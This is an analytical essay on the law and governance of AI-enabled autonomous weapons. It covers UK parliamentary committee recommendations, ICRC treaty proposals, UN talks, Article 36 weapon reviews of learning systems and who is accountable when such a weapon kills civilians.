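IHL therefore seems to require informed human judgement about every attack, and a chance to call it off where feasible, but not a fixed amount of control. Recommendation 21 is sound if "sufficient" means enough control for a commander to make those judgements. It can't set a single threshold, because the amount of control needed depends on the setting.

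### The munition that hunts radars

Hinds wanted a ban on unpredictable weapons, but Lubell questioned whether predictability was the right test. His example was a loitering munition that circles over an area searching for radar signals. Its user doesn't know which radar it will strike, or when, and it may find nothing and destroy itself. Lubell argued that such a weapon could be unpredictable and still reliable, if everything it can do is lawful. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, works roughly like this, though Laura Nolan told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that it doesn't really use AI.

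Suppose a commander sends the munition over a desert for two hours, set to respond to one model of enemy air-defence radar. These radars are military by nature, so the principle of distinction is met whichever one the munition hits. If she knows that no civilians are near the possible sites, she can expect almost no civilian harm. She has then assessed every possible strike without knowing which one will happen.

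Now suppose she sends it over a city, where the enemy has put one of the radars on the roof of a block of flats. The munition is as reliable as before and its target is still a military objective, so the attack can satisfy distinction. But she didn't know that radar was there and has not weighed its value against the lives of the people underneath, which leaves proportionality unresolved.

Lubell is right that a commander does not need to predict the exact strike, but whether everything a weapon might do is lawful depends on where and when someone uses it. The ICRC's proposed ban would not necessarily cover his example of a familiar munition over an empty desert, because it applies to weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

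Nolan told a story she had heard from the MIT safety researcher Nancy Leveson about a navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile on a training flight. The aircraft had a simple automatic function that switched to another firing tube if the selected one was blocked, and the pilot fired a live missile instead. The function worked correctly, but it could not take into account that this was an exercise.

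### Whether machines could comply better than soldiers

The committee also thought AI-enabled autonomous weapons might bring greater speed, efficiency and accuracy, and could reduce casualties (conclusion 13). It asked the government to fund the necessary research and to compare such weapons with human-operated and non-AI systems, including the mistakes those systems make (recommendation 14). The government answered that it would explore where AI can outperform people, but that its priority was to get the best out of people and machines working together.

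Murray gave the case for optimism. A machine can take in more information than a soldier and isn't affected by fatigue, adrenaline or a desire for revenge. Software could also model the likely effects of an attack from details such as the make-up of a building, which would help a commander take precautions. But software used this way supports the commander's decision and doesn't require an autonomous weapon.

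Hinds replied that the argument lacked empirical evidence, because it compared a bad human decision with a hypothetically good result from a machine. When Lord Grocott asked for specific examples of autonomous weapons improving compliance, she could not give any that fell within the ICRC's definition. She could think of many that improved military advantage, such as air defences that react faster than people. She also distinguished precision from autonomy. Better guidance helps a weapon hit what someone aimed it at, and a remotely piloted drone can have the same guidance. An autonomous weapon is less precise in one respect, because its user chooses a category of target rather than a specific one.

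Taking the soldier out does not eliminate human error. Taniel Yusef, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who also works with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, pointed out that people choose and label the training data and decide where the software draws its boundaries. A small change to one of those boundaries might stop the system from recognising a protected person, such as a child.

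Lubell raised a problem that remains even if the weapons become more accurate. Suppose an ammunition store stands next to some flats. A commander with an ordinary bomb expects an attack to kill 30 civilians, judges that excessive and calls it off. If she had a more precise weapon, she might expect three deaths, judge that proportionate and go ahead. Three people would then die who would otherwise have lived. Precision also saves lives in attacks that would have happened anyway, so a test of accuracy alone would not show whether civilians gain overall, which depends partly on how many extra attacks become lawful.

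Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not settle the question either. The deaths of three Ukrainian civilians in a reported autonomous drone strike, and the strike on a school in the Iran war, show that these technologies can contribute to disaster, but not how often soldiers without them would have done the same. The ICRC reported in 2026 that forces still typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. A good record under those conditions would be little guide to how the weapons would perform in a city. The public evidence still seems to lack the comparison the committee asked for.

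### The case for new law

In recommendation 25, the committee called for the "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. It wanted states to agree on what makes a system compliant with IHL, with human moral agency at the centre, and to prohibit systems that do not comply. It also wanted Britain to lead the effort. The instrument could be either a binding treaty or non-binding measures that clarify existing law, according to UK Parliament's press notice, *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*.

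The ICRC wants a treaty with two prohibitions. One would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, especially those in which machine learning makes the system opaque or changes how it works after activation. The other would cover weapons designed or used to target people. All other autonomous weapons would be subject to limits:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature.
- Users would have to limit the duration, area and scale of each operation.
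- Users could deploy them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off.

The launcher-hunting drone could comply with the rules if its crew kept it over empty country and had a working link to call it back. Sending it over a town would break them, however well it recognised launchers.

Lubell doubted that new law was needed. Calling the existing rules insufficient would admit a gap that others could exploit during the years it takes to write a treaty. He also expected any treaty to use general phrases like "context-appropriate human involvement", so armed forces would still need detailed guidance. And if a weapon can't tell a child from a soldier, using it against people is already unlawful. Hinds answered that states had debated for nearly ten years what existing law requires of these weapons and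 still disagreed, and a general rule gives little protection when each state decides for itself what it means.

The two positions differ mainly over the proposed ban on weapons that target people. Lubell sees the inability to recognise surrender as a technological problem that engineers may one day solve, in which case existing law might permit such weapons. The ICRC would still ban them, because it also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine process replace a human decision to kill. Lubell accepted that states could legitimately legislate for ethical reasons, but said they would be choosing to do so, not fixing a defect in existing law.

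The government opposed a treaty for the same two reasons it opposed a definition. It argued that IHL was already enough and that adversaries would exploit new rules. In April 2024, the Earl of Minto told peers that a swift international instrument would be "a gift to our adversaries", according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Hamilton had raised a similar concern with Hinds in 2023, saying that Vladimir Putin did not seem to worry about treaties. She replied that Britain's obligations under IHL do not depend on what its enemy does.

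The government's argument that IHL already prohibits everything objectionable is hard to reconcile with its argument that a treaty would hold Britain back. A treaty that restated IHL would place no new limits on Britain. If a treaty would hold Britain back, it must forbid something the law now allows, and ministers should say what they want to keep, other than weapons with autonomous functions that they never use.

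### Negotiations at the UN

Britain has supported international statements on autonomous weapons while resisting a new ban. Article 36 noted that Britain endorsed a joint statement at the UN General Assembly in 2022. Seventy states backed the statement, which called for "appropriate" human control, judgement and involvement, but Van Benthem observed that they would disagree about what was appropriate.

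In May 2023, two months after co-sponsoring the draft articles in the CCW, the UK joined 51 other states in a statement that IHL automatically prohibits some weapons. It also proposed that the expert group write an authoritative account of how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. Later that year, it agreed to a new mandate for the group, to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. The group's main product was the rolling text, the draft that the UK backed in 2025. According to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the defence minister Luke Pollard told MPs in June 2025 that compliance with IHL was "absolutely essential" and that the UK was engaging through the UN and other processes.

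Shortly before the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) reported that the conference was due to consider a possible basis for an instrument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, but not Britain, proposed starting them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

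Løvold reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributed the weakened result to American opposition. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

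Russia worked hard to prevent a treaty, which is difficult to reconcile with Minto's argument that one would help Britain's adversaries. Perhaps Russia wanted no limits on its own weapons, but that suggests it expected a treaty to disadvantage it in some way.

The CCW, which Britain has called the most appropriate forum, decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block an agreement. Van Benthem told the committee in 2023 that she was not hopeful of a binding protocol there, but that states might still agree on more of what existing law requires. She added that each disappointment could give states more reason to negotiate elsewhere, as they had done over cluster munitions.

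## Legal review before use and accountability after it

States have not agreed on a treaty for autonomous weapons, so the main legal check before such a weapon reaches the battlefield is each state's own review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The Protocol leaves the procedure to each state.

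### How Britain reviews a weapon

Serving military lawyers review British weapons at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a Ministry of Defence think tank in Shrivenham. The ministry's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes a legal team with a lawyer from each of the three services. One lawyer follows a project and drafts the review, the procurement team checks that the lawyer has understood the technology, and a second lawyer also signs the review. In Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), the defence minister Baroness Goldie gave the same account of who does the reviews.

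The lawyers normally advise at three points: when the MoD commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished weapon enters service. If troops need something urgently, the lawyers can give their advice orally and write it up later. They also review weapons that an ally has already reviewed, because states have different obligations and interpret the shared ones differently.

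The reviews cover equipment that few people would call a weapon, such as laser designators and software for processing target data. The software in Murray's example, which finds a target for an ordinary fighter jet, would therefore need a review, although it falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Britain's lack of a definition of autonomous weapons matters less for these reviews than it does elsewhere.

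According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, a reviewer first asks whether Article 36 covers the item, and then whether a specific rule bans or restricts it, as a treaty does for chemical weapons. If no specific rule does, the reviewer turns to general rules, such as the ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every way someone might misuse it, and does not consider ethics or cost.

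A reviewer can also attach conditions to a weapon's approval. Buchan imagines an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle's use to settings where it is accurate.

The public can read about this process but not normally its results. The MoD says reviews inherently deal with classified material on how weapons perform and how forces use them. That is a fair reason to withhold test data, but as Buchan notes, secrecy also makes people doubt whether states review weapons rigorously, or at all.

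### Software that changes after approval

An AI-enabled weapon may change after it passes legal review, whereas a rifle will be much the same ten years later. Engineers may update the weapon's software every month, and some systems could keep learning from what they encounter. Lubell asked the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee how lawyers can review a weapon that will change constantly afterwards, sometimes through its own learning, and when they need to review it again.

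Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguished between adapting and learning in his evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee. A drone that flies lower in fog because engineers programmed it to is adapting, and testers can predict what it will do. A drone that keeps changing its own settings for recognising tanks is learning, and Boulanin said it would need a new legal review to check that the learning had not made it indiscriminate. If forces used learning at all, he expected the system to learn during a mission and then stay out of use until people had retested and reassessed it. But if the learning takes effect at once, the weapon spends the rest of the mission in a state that nobody has reviewed. The ICRC thinks that weapons whose functioning changes after activation may be indiscriminate by nature, in which case they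 would fail the review outright.

Reviewers also depend on test results that may be unreliable. Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs told the committee that the same test of such a system may give different results each time, and that it was unclear whether anyone had a proven method for testing these systems. Buchan adds that a system may distinguish soldiers from civilians very well in trials without anyone knowing why, so its record could be "more luck than judgement". He thinks reviewers may have to limit a system to defence, stable surroundings or direct human control if technical experts can't show that it is explainable, predictable and secure. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, reviewers may have to reject it.

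The three review points also suit tanks and ships better than software. Sari and Evans (2026) say in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that start-ups often build military AI with private money and look for a government buyer afterwards. Article 36 doesn't apply to a company working independently of government, so the lawyers may first see a system years after its main design decisions were made. The MoD might then have to choose between an expensive redesign and deploying a system that could break the law. Sari and Evans want the MoD to tell companies early and in detail what the law requires.

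### From the open sea to a crowded coast

Suppose the Navy buys a target-recognition system for armed drones that hunt enemy warships. Testers find that it mistakes one civilian vessel in a thousand for a warship, and the lawyers approve it for use on the open sea. A year later, engineers retrain it on new images to recognise small attack boats as well. The Navy then moves it to a coast full of ferries and fishing boats.

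The MoD said in 2016 that "any change" in a system's use or capability would lead to further review. On that wording, the retraining requires a new review because the system can now recognise another kind of target. The move to the coast also requires one because the use has changed, even though the software is the same.

The move to the coast may be the more dangerous change. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the drones would falsely identify a civilian vessel as a target about once every 200 days if they came across five a day on the open sea, but about once every two days if they came across 500 a day near the coast. The error rate would probably also rise, since a fishing boat looks more like a small attack boat than like a destroyer.

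The UK Government used different wording in its February 2024 reply to the committee, saying that a new review "would be appropriate" if a system update led to "material changes to the nature" of a weapon or capability. Adding a kind of target is probably material. Retraining on better pictures of the same warships might not be, although it could still change which civilian vessels the system misidentifies. The move to the coast involves no update, so on a literal reading it would not trigger a review. The government did accept that a new operating environment may mean retesting, as Drone Wars' *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) noted. But a test measures how well a system works, and someone still has to decide whether using it would be lawful.

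Buchan also favours a test of material change, and rejects the view that lawyers must review an AI weapon continuously. He argues that software that defends a state's own network would need a new review if engineers modified it to attack an enemy's network, but a drone would not need one just because it had become lighter and used less fuel. He cites the MoD's 2016 wording in support, so the department may have meant the same thing. A literal rule of "any change" would be hard to apply to software that engineers update every week, especially with a team as small as the one the MoD described in 2016.

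Without a stated threshold for what counts as a "material" change, someone has to judge each update, and a project team with a deadline has a reason to judge it minor. A series of small updates could also add up to a very different system without any of them seeming material. The MoD could require a new review when retraining adds a type of target, the error rate for civilian objects rises by more than a set amount, or a force wants to use the weapon outside the conditions in its approval. It could publish these triggers and keep the figures secret.

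Conditions on a system's approval already require further legal review for some changes in its use. If the lawyers approved the system only for the open sea, the Navy could not properly move it to the coast without going back to them. This works only if the lawyers wrote that condition and the officers planning the move know about it.

### Recommendation 22 and the guidance since

In Recommendation 22, the committee said that the government must demonstrate to Parliament that it has an effective system for reviewing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, particularly those that continue to learn after deployment. It said this should include thresholds for a new review.

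The government replied that developers can expect a repeated process rather than a simple "review and release" event. It accepted that learning systems may pose particular problems and that its procedures would have to adapt. It cited the testimony and private briefings it had given during the inquiry as evidence of openness. Although it agreed with the committee in principle, it named no threshold beyond material change and did not show Parliament how a review of a learning weapon would work, as the committee had wanted.

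Public guidance has not filled the gap. Sari and Evans found that one section of JSP 936, the MoD's rulebook for AI, has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and only three on law. They also found that the rulebook has a section on ethical governance but no equivalent on legal governance. The ICRC published its guide to weapons reviews in 2006. In 2019, The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* said an update was coming, but the 2006 edition still appears to be current. Australia has gone further than Britain. Buchan reports that its 2024 guide extends reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole lifecycle. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws lessons from cyber weapons, which also evolve, about when learning systems need another review.

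### What national reviews cannot do

According to Buchan, Israel, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, has called legal reviews of weapons the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare. But he also cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct them, while more than 170 are parties to the Protocol. Two states that review the same weapon can reach different conclusions, which is one reason Britain repeats its allies' reviews.

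Sari and Evans point out that Article 36 requires a state to determine whether using a weapon would be lawful, but doesn't forbid the state to develop or keep a weapon that fails this review.

A more basic limit is that lawyers review a weapon before anyone knows where it will strike, so they can't make the judgements IHL requires of the people planning an attack. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, argued that if states carry out their reviews, the legal difficulty lies in how forces operate the systems. The government partly agreed, saying that reviews do not "sit alone" in governing the use of weapons.

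Minor concluded in her evidence that additional international law is necessary. States could also respond to the weaknesses of national reviews by agreeing to share their methods and standards, so those weaknesses don't prove that new law is needed. But national reviews are a poor substitute for common rules, because they are secret and most countries do not seem to conduct them.

### Who is responsible

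Even a careful review will not prevent every unlawful strike. The committee concluded that human decision-making is central to legal accountability and that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" (conclusion 23). It therefore asked the government to build meaningful human control into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon it deploys, so that the government can clearly assign accountability to people (recommendation 24). The reasoning is that a person can fairly be held accountable for a strike only if they had some real influence over it.

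Accountability covers several legal questions, and the answers can differ for the same strike. A state is responsible whenever it breaks its obligations under international law. Van Benthem told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that, for many of those obligations, nobody has to prove intent or recklessness. Other states can respond with countermeasures such as sanctions, or go to court if one has jurisdiction. Deverell warned that states can use these measures to seek compliance but cannot guarantee it.

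Individuals can be guilty of war crimes, which are serious violations of IHL. Sari and Evans explain that the Geneva Conventions Act 1957 makes it a crime in Britain to commit a grave breach of the Conventions or to help someone else commit one. Grave breaches include launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm.

Commanders are liable for crimes they order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they are also liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because a machine can't commit a crime. Lord Hamilton suggested a simpler approach, in which military commanders are responsible whatever the weapon. This approach works well for the decision to launch, but less well for a defect that no commander could have noticed.

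The law covers developers less fully. Private companies are not parties to the Geneva Conventions. If a company acts on the MoD's instructions or under its control, the company's conduct counts as the state's, and its staff could be guilty of aiding a grave breach. But those crimes concern what happens in war, and an engineer who made a careless choice years earlier would rarely have known about a particular attack. Ovink added that companies often divide the work so finely that engineers can't easily follow the consequences of their decisions.

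Sari and Evans discuss a fictional case from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in which a commander relies on AI advice and an attack kills too many civilians. In its commentary, the laboratory asks whether the commander or the developers were responsible. Sari and Evans answer that the commander almost certainly broke the duty to take precautions, whatever the developers did.

### Investigating a strike

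Suppose the Navy's system, now on the coast, sinks a fishing boat and kills its crew of four. Lubell told the committee that accountability is simpler than people had made it seem, because an autonomous weapon is a tool and armed forces already know how to investigate when a tool goes wrong.

On his account, investigators would start with the commander. If she meant to hit civilians, or knowingly ignored the operating instructions, she is responsible. If the weapon was approved only for the open sea, they would ask whether she knew about that limit. If she used the system properly, they would look for a mechanical fault, such as a loose wire, and then examine the software if they found none. They may find a design flaw, or learn that the system had encountered something new to it, such as a local type of boat. Engineers can then try to correct the problem. If nobody can explain the strike,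 the Navy must take the weapon out of use. A commander or military that keeps using a weapon after learning that it malfunctions is accountable for that choice.

This is a sensible way to find out what happened, but it identifies a culpable person mainly at the beginning and the end. A mechanical or software fault may lead only to a repair. Murray would extend the inquiry to engineers, testers and buyers by asking whether each component's makers had designed it to be capable of its task and whether the force had used it in the intended circumstances. Investigators should also ask whether anyone ordered a new review after the retraining. If the law required one and the MoD skipped it, Britain would have breached Article 36 even if no individual had committed a crime.

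Hinds objected that most legal systems require intent for individual criminal responsibility. A system that keeps learning may produce a result that no human intended and that may not be a malfunction. The Navy's software might have learned that it catches more attack boats by treating every small, fast boat as hostile. Investigators following Lubell's sequence would then find no malfunction, and nobody would be guilty of a crime for the four deaths.

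She is right about that first strike, but the same can happen when the guidance on an ordinary bomb fails, because the law doesn't treat every wrongful death in war as a crime. Her objection has more force when people deploy a weapon knowing that it may behave in ways they cannot foresee, because they accept the risk of deaths they do not intend.

The law is partly unsettled on whether accepting that risk is enough for liability. Lord Browne observed that recklessness can be enough for murder and asked why IHL should be different. Van Benthem replied that the two are separate bodies of law with separate standards, and that states still needed to clarify whether a party to a conflict can violate the ban on attacking civilians through recklessness. If the criminal law covered recklessness, an officer who sent the retrained system to a crowded coast without a review might be criminally liable.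 If it required intent, she would probably escape conviction, although the state could still be responsible.

Hinds described two proposals from SIPRI's work that might narrow the gap. The first is traceability, which means being able to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to the people who developed and used it. In the fishing boat case, that would require records of who chose the new training images, who approved the update and who sent the system to the coast. Such records would help investigators at every stage of Lubell's sequence, but they can't prove intent if nobody had it.

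The other proposal is deemed responsibility, in which the rules name people in advance who will be held responsible for a weapon even if investigators can't trace the result to anyone's intention. Someone would then always answer for a strike, but Hinds left open whether this would be fair and whether military users would accept it. Deemed responsibility seems a reasonable basis for dismissal or discipline, as long as the named person had the power to stop the weapon being used. Imprisoning someone for a result they neither intended nor could have foreseen would be much harder to justify.

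The government "entirely" agreed that responsibility cannot pass to machines. It said that new technology fits into its existing system of accountability, which relies on duty holders, who answer for the safety of an activity, and on the chain of command, rules of engagement and operational procedures. This is a good account of whose job it was to prevent a failure, but it doesn't meet Hinds's objection, because a strike that nobody intended or can explain can still happen when the duty holder has done the job properly.

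The government's broad view of human involvement makes accountability harder to establish, because after the fishing boat sinks, the software's trainer, the tester, the lawyer and the commander could each blame someone else. JSP 936 requires a statement of who is ultimately accountable, which reduces this risk and comes close to deemed responsibility. But the government did not say in its reply to the committee what consequences that person would face if the cause of a strike remained unknown.
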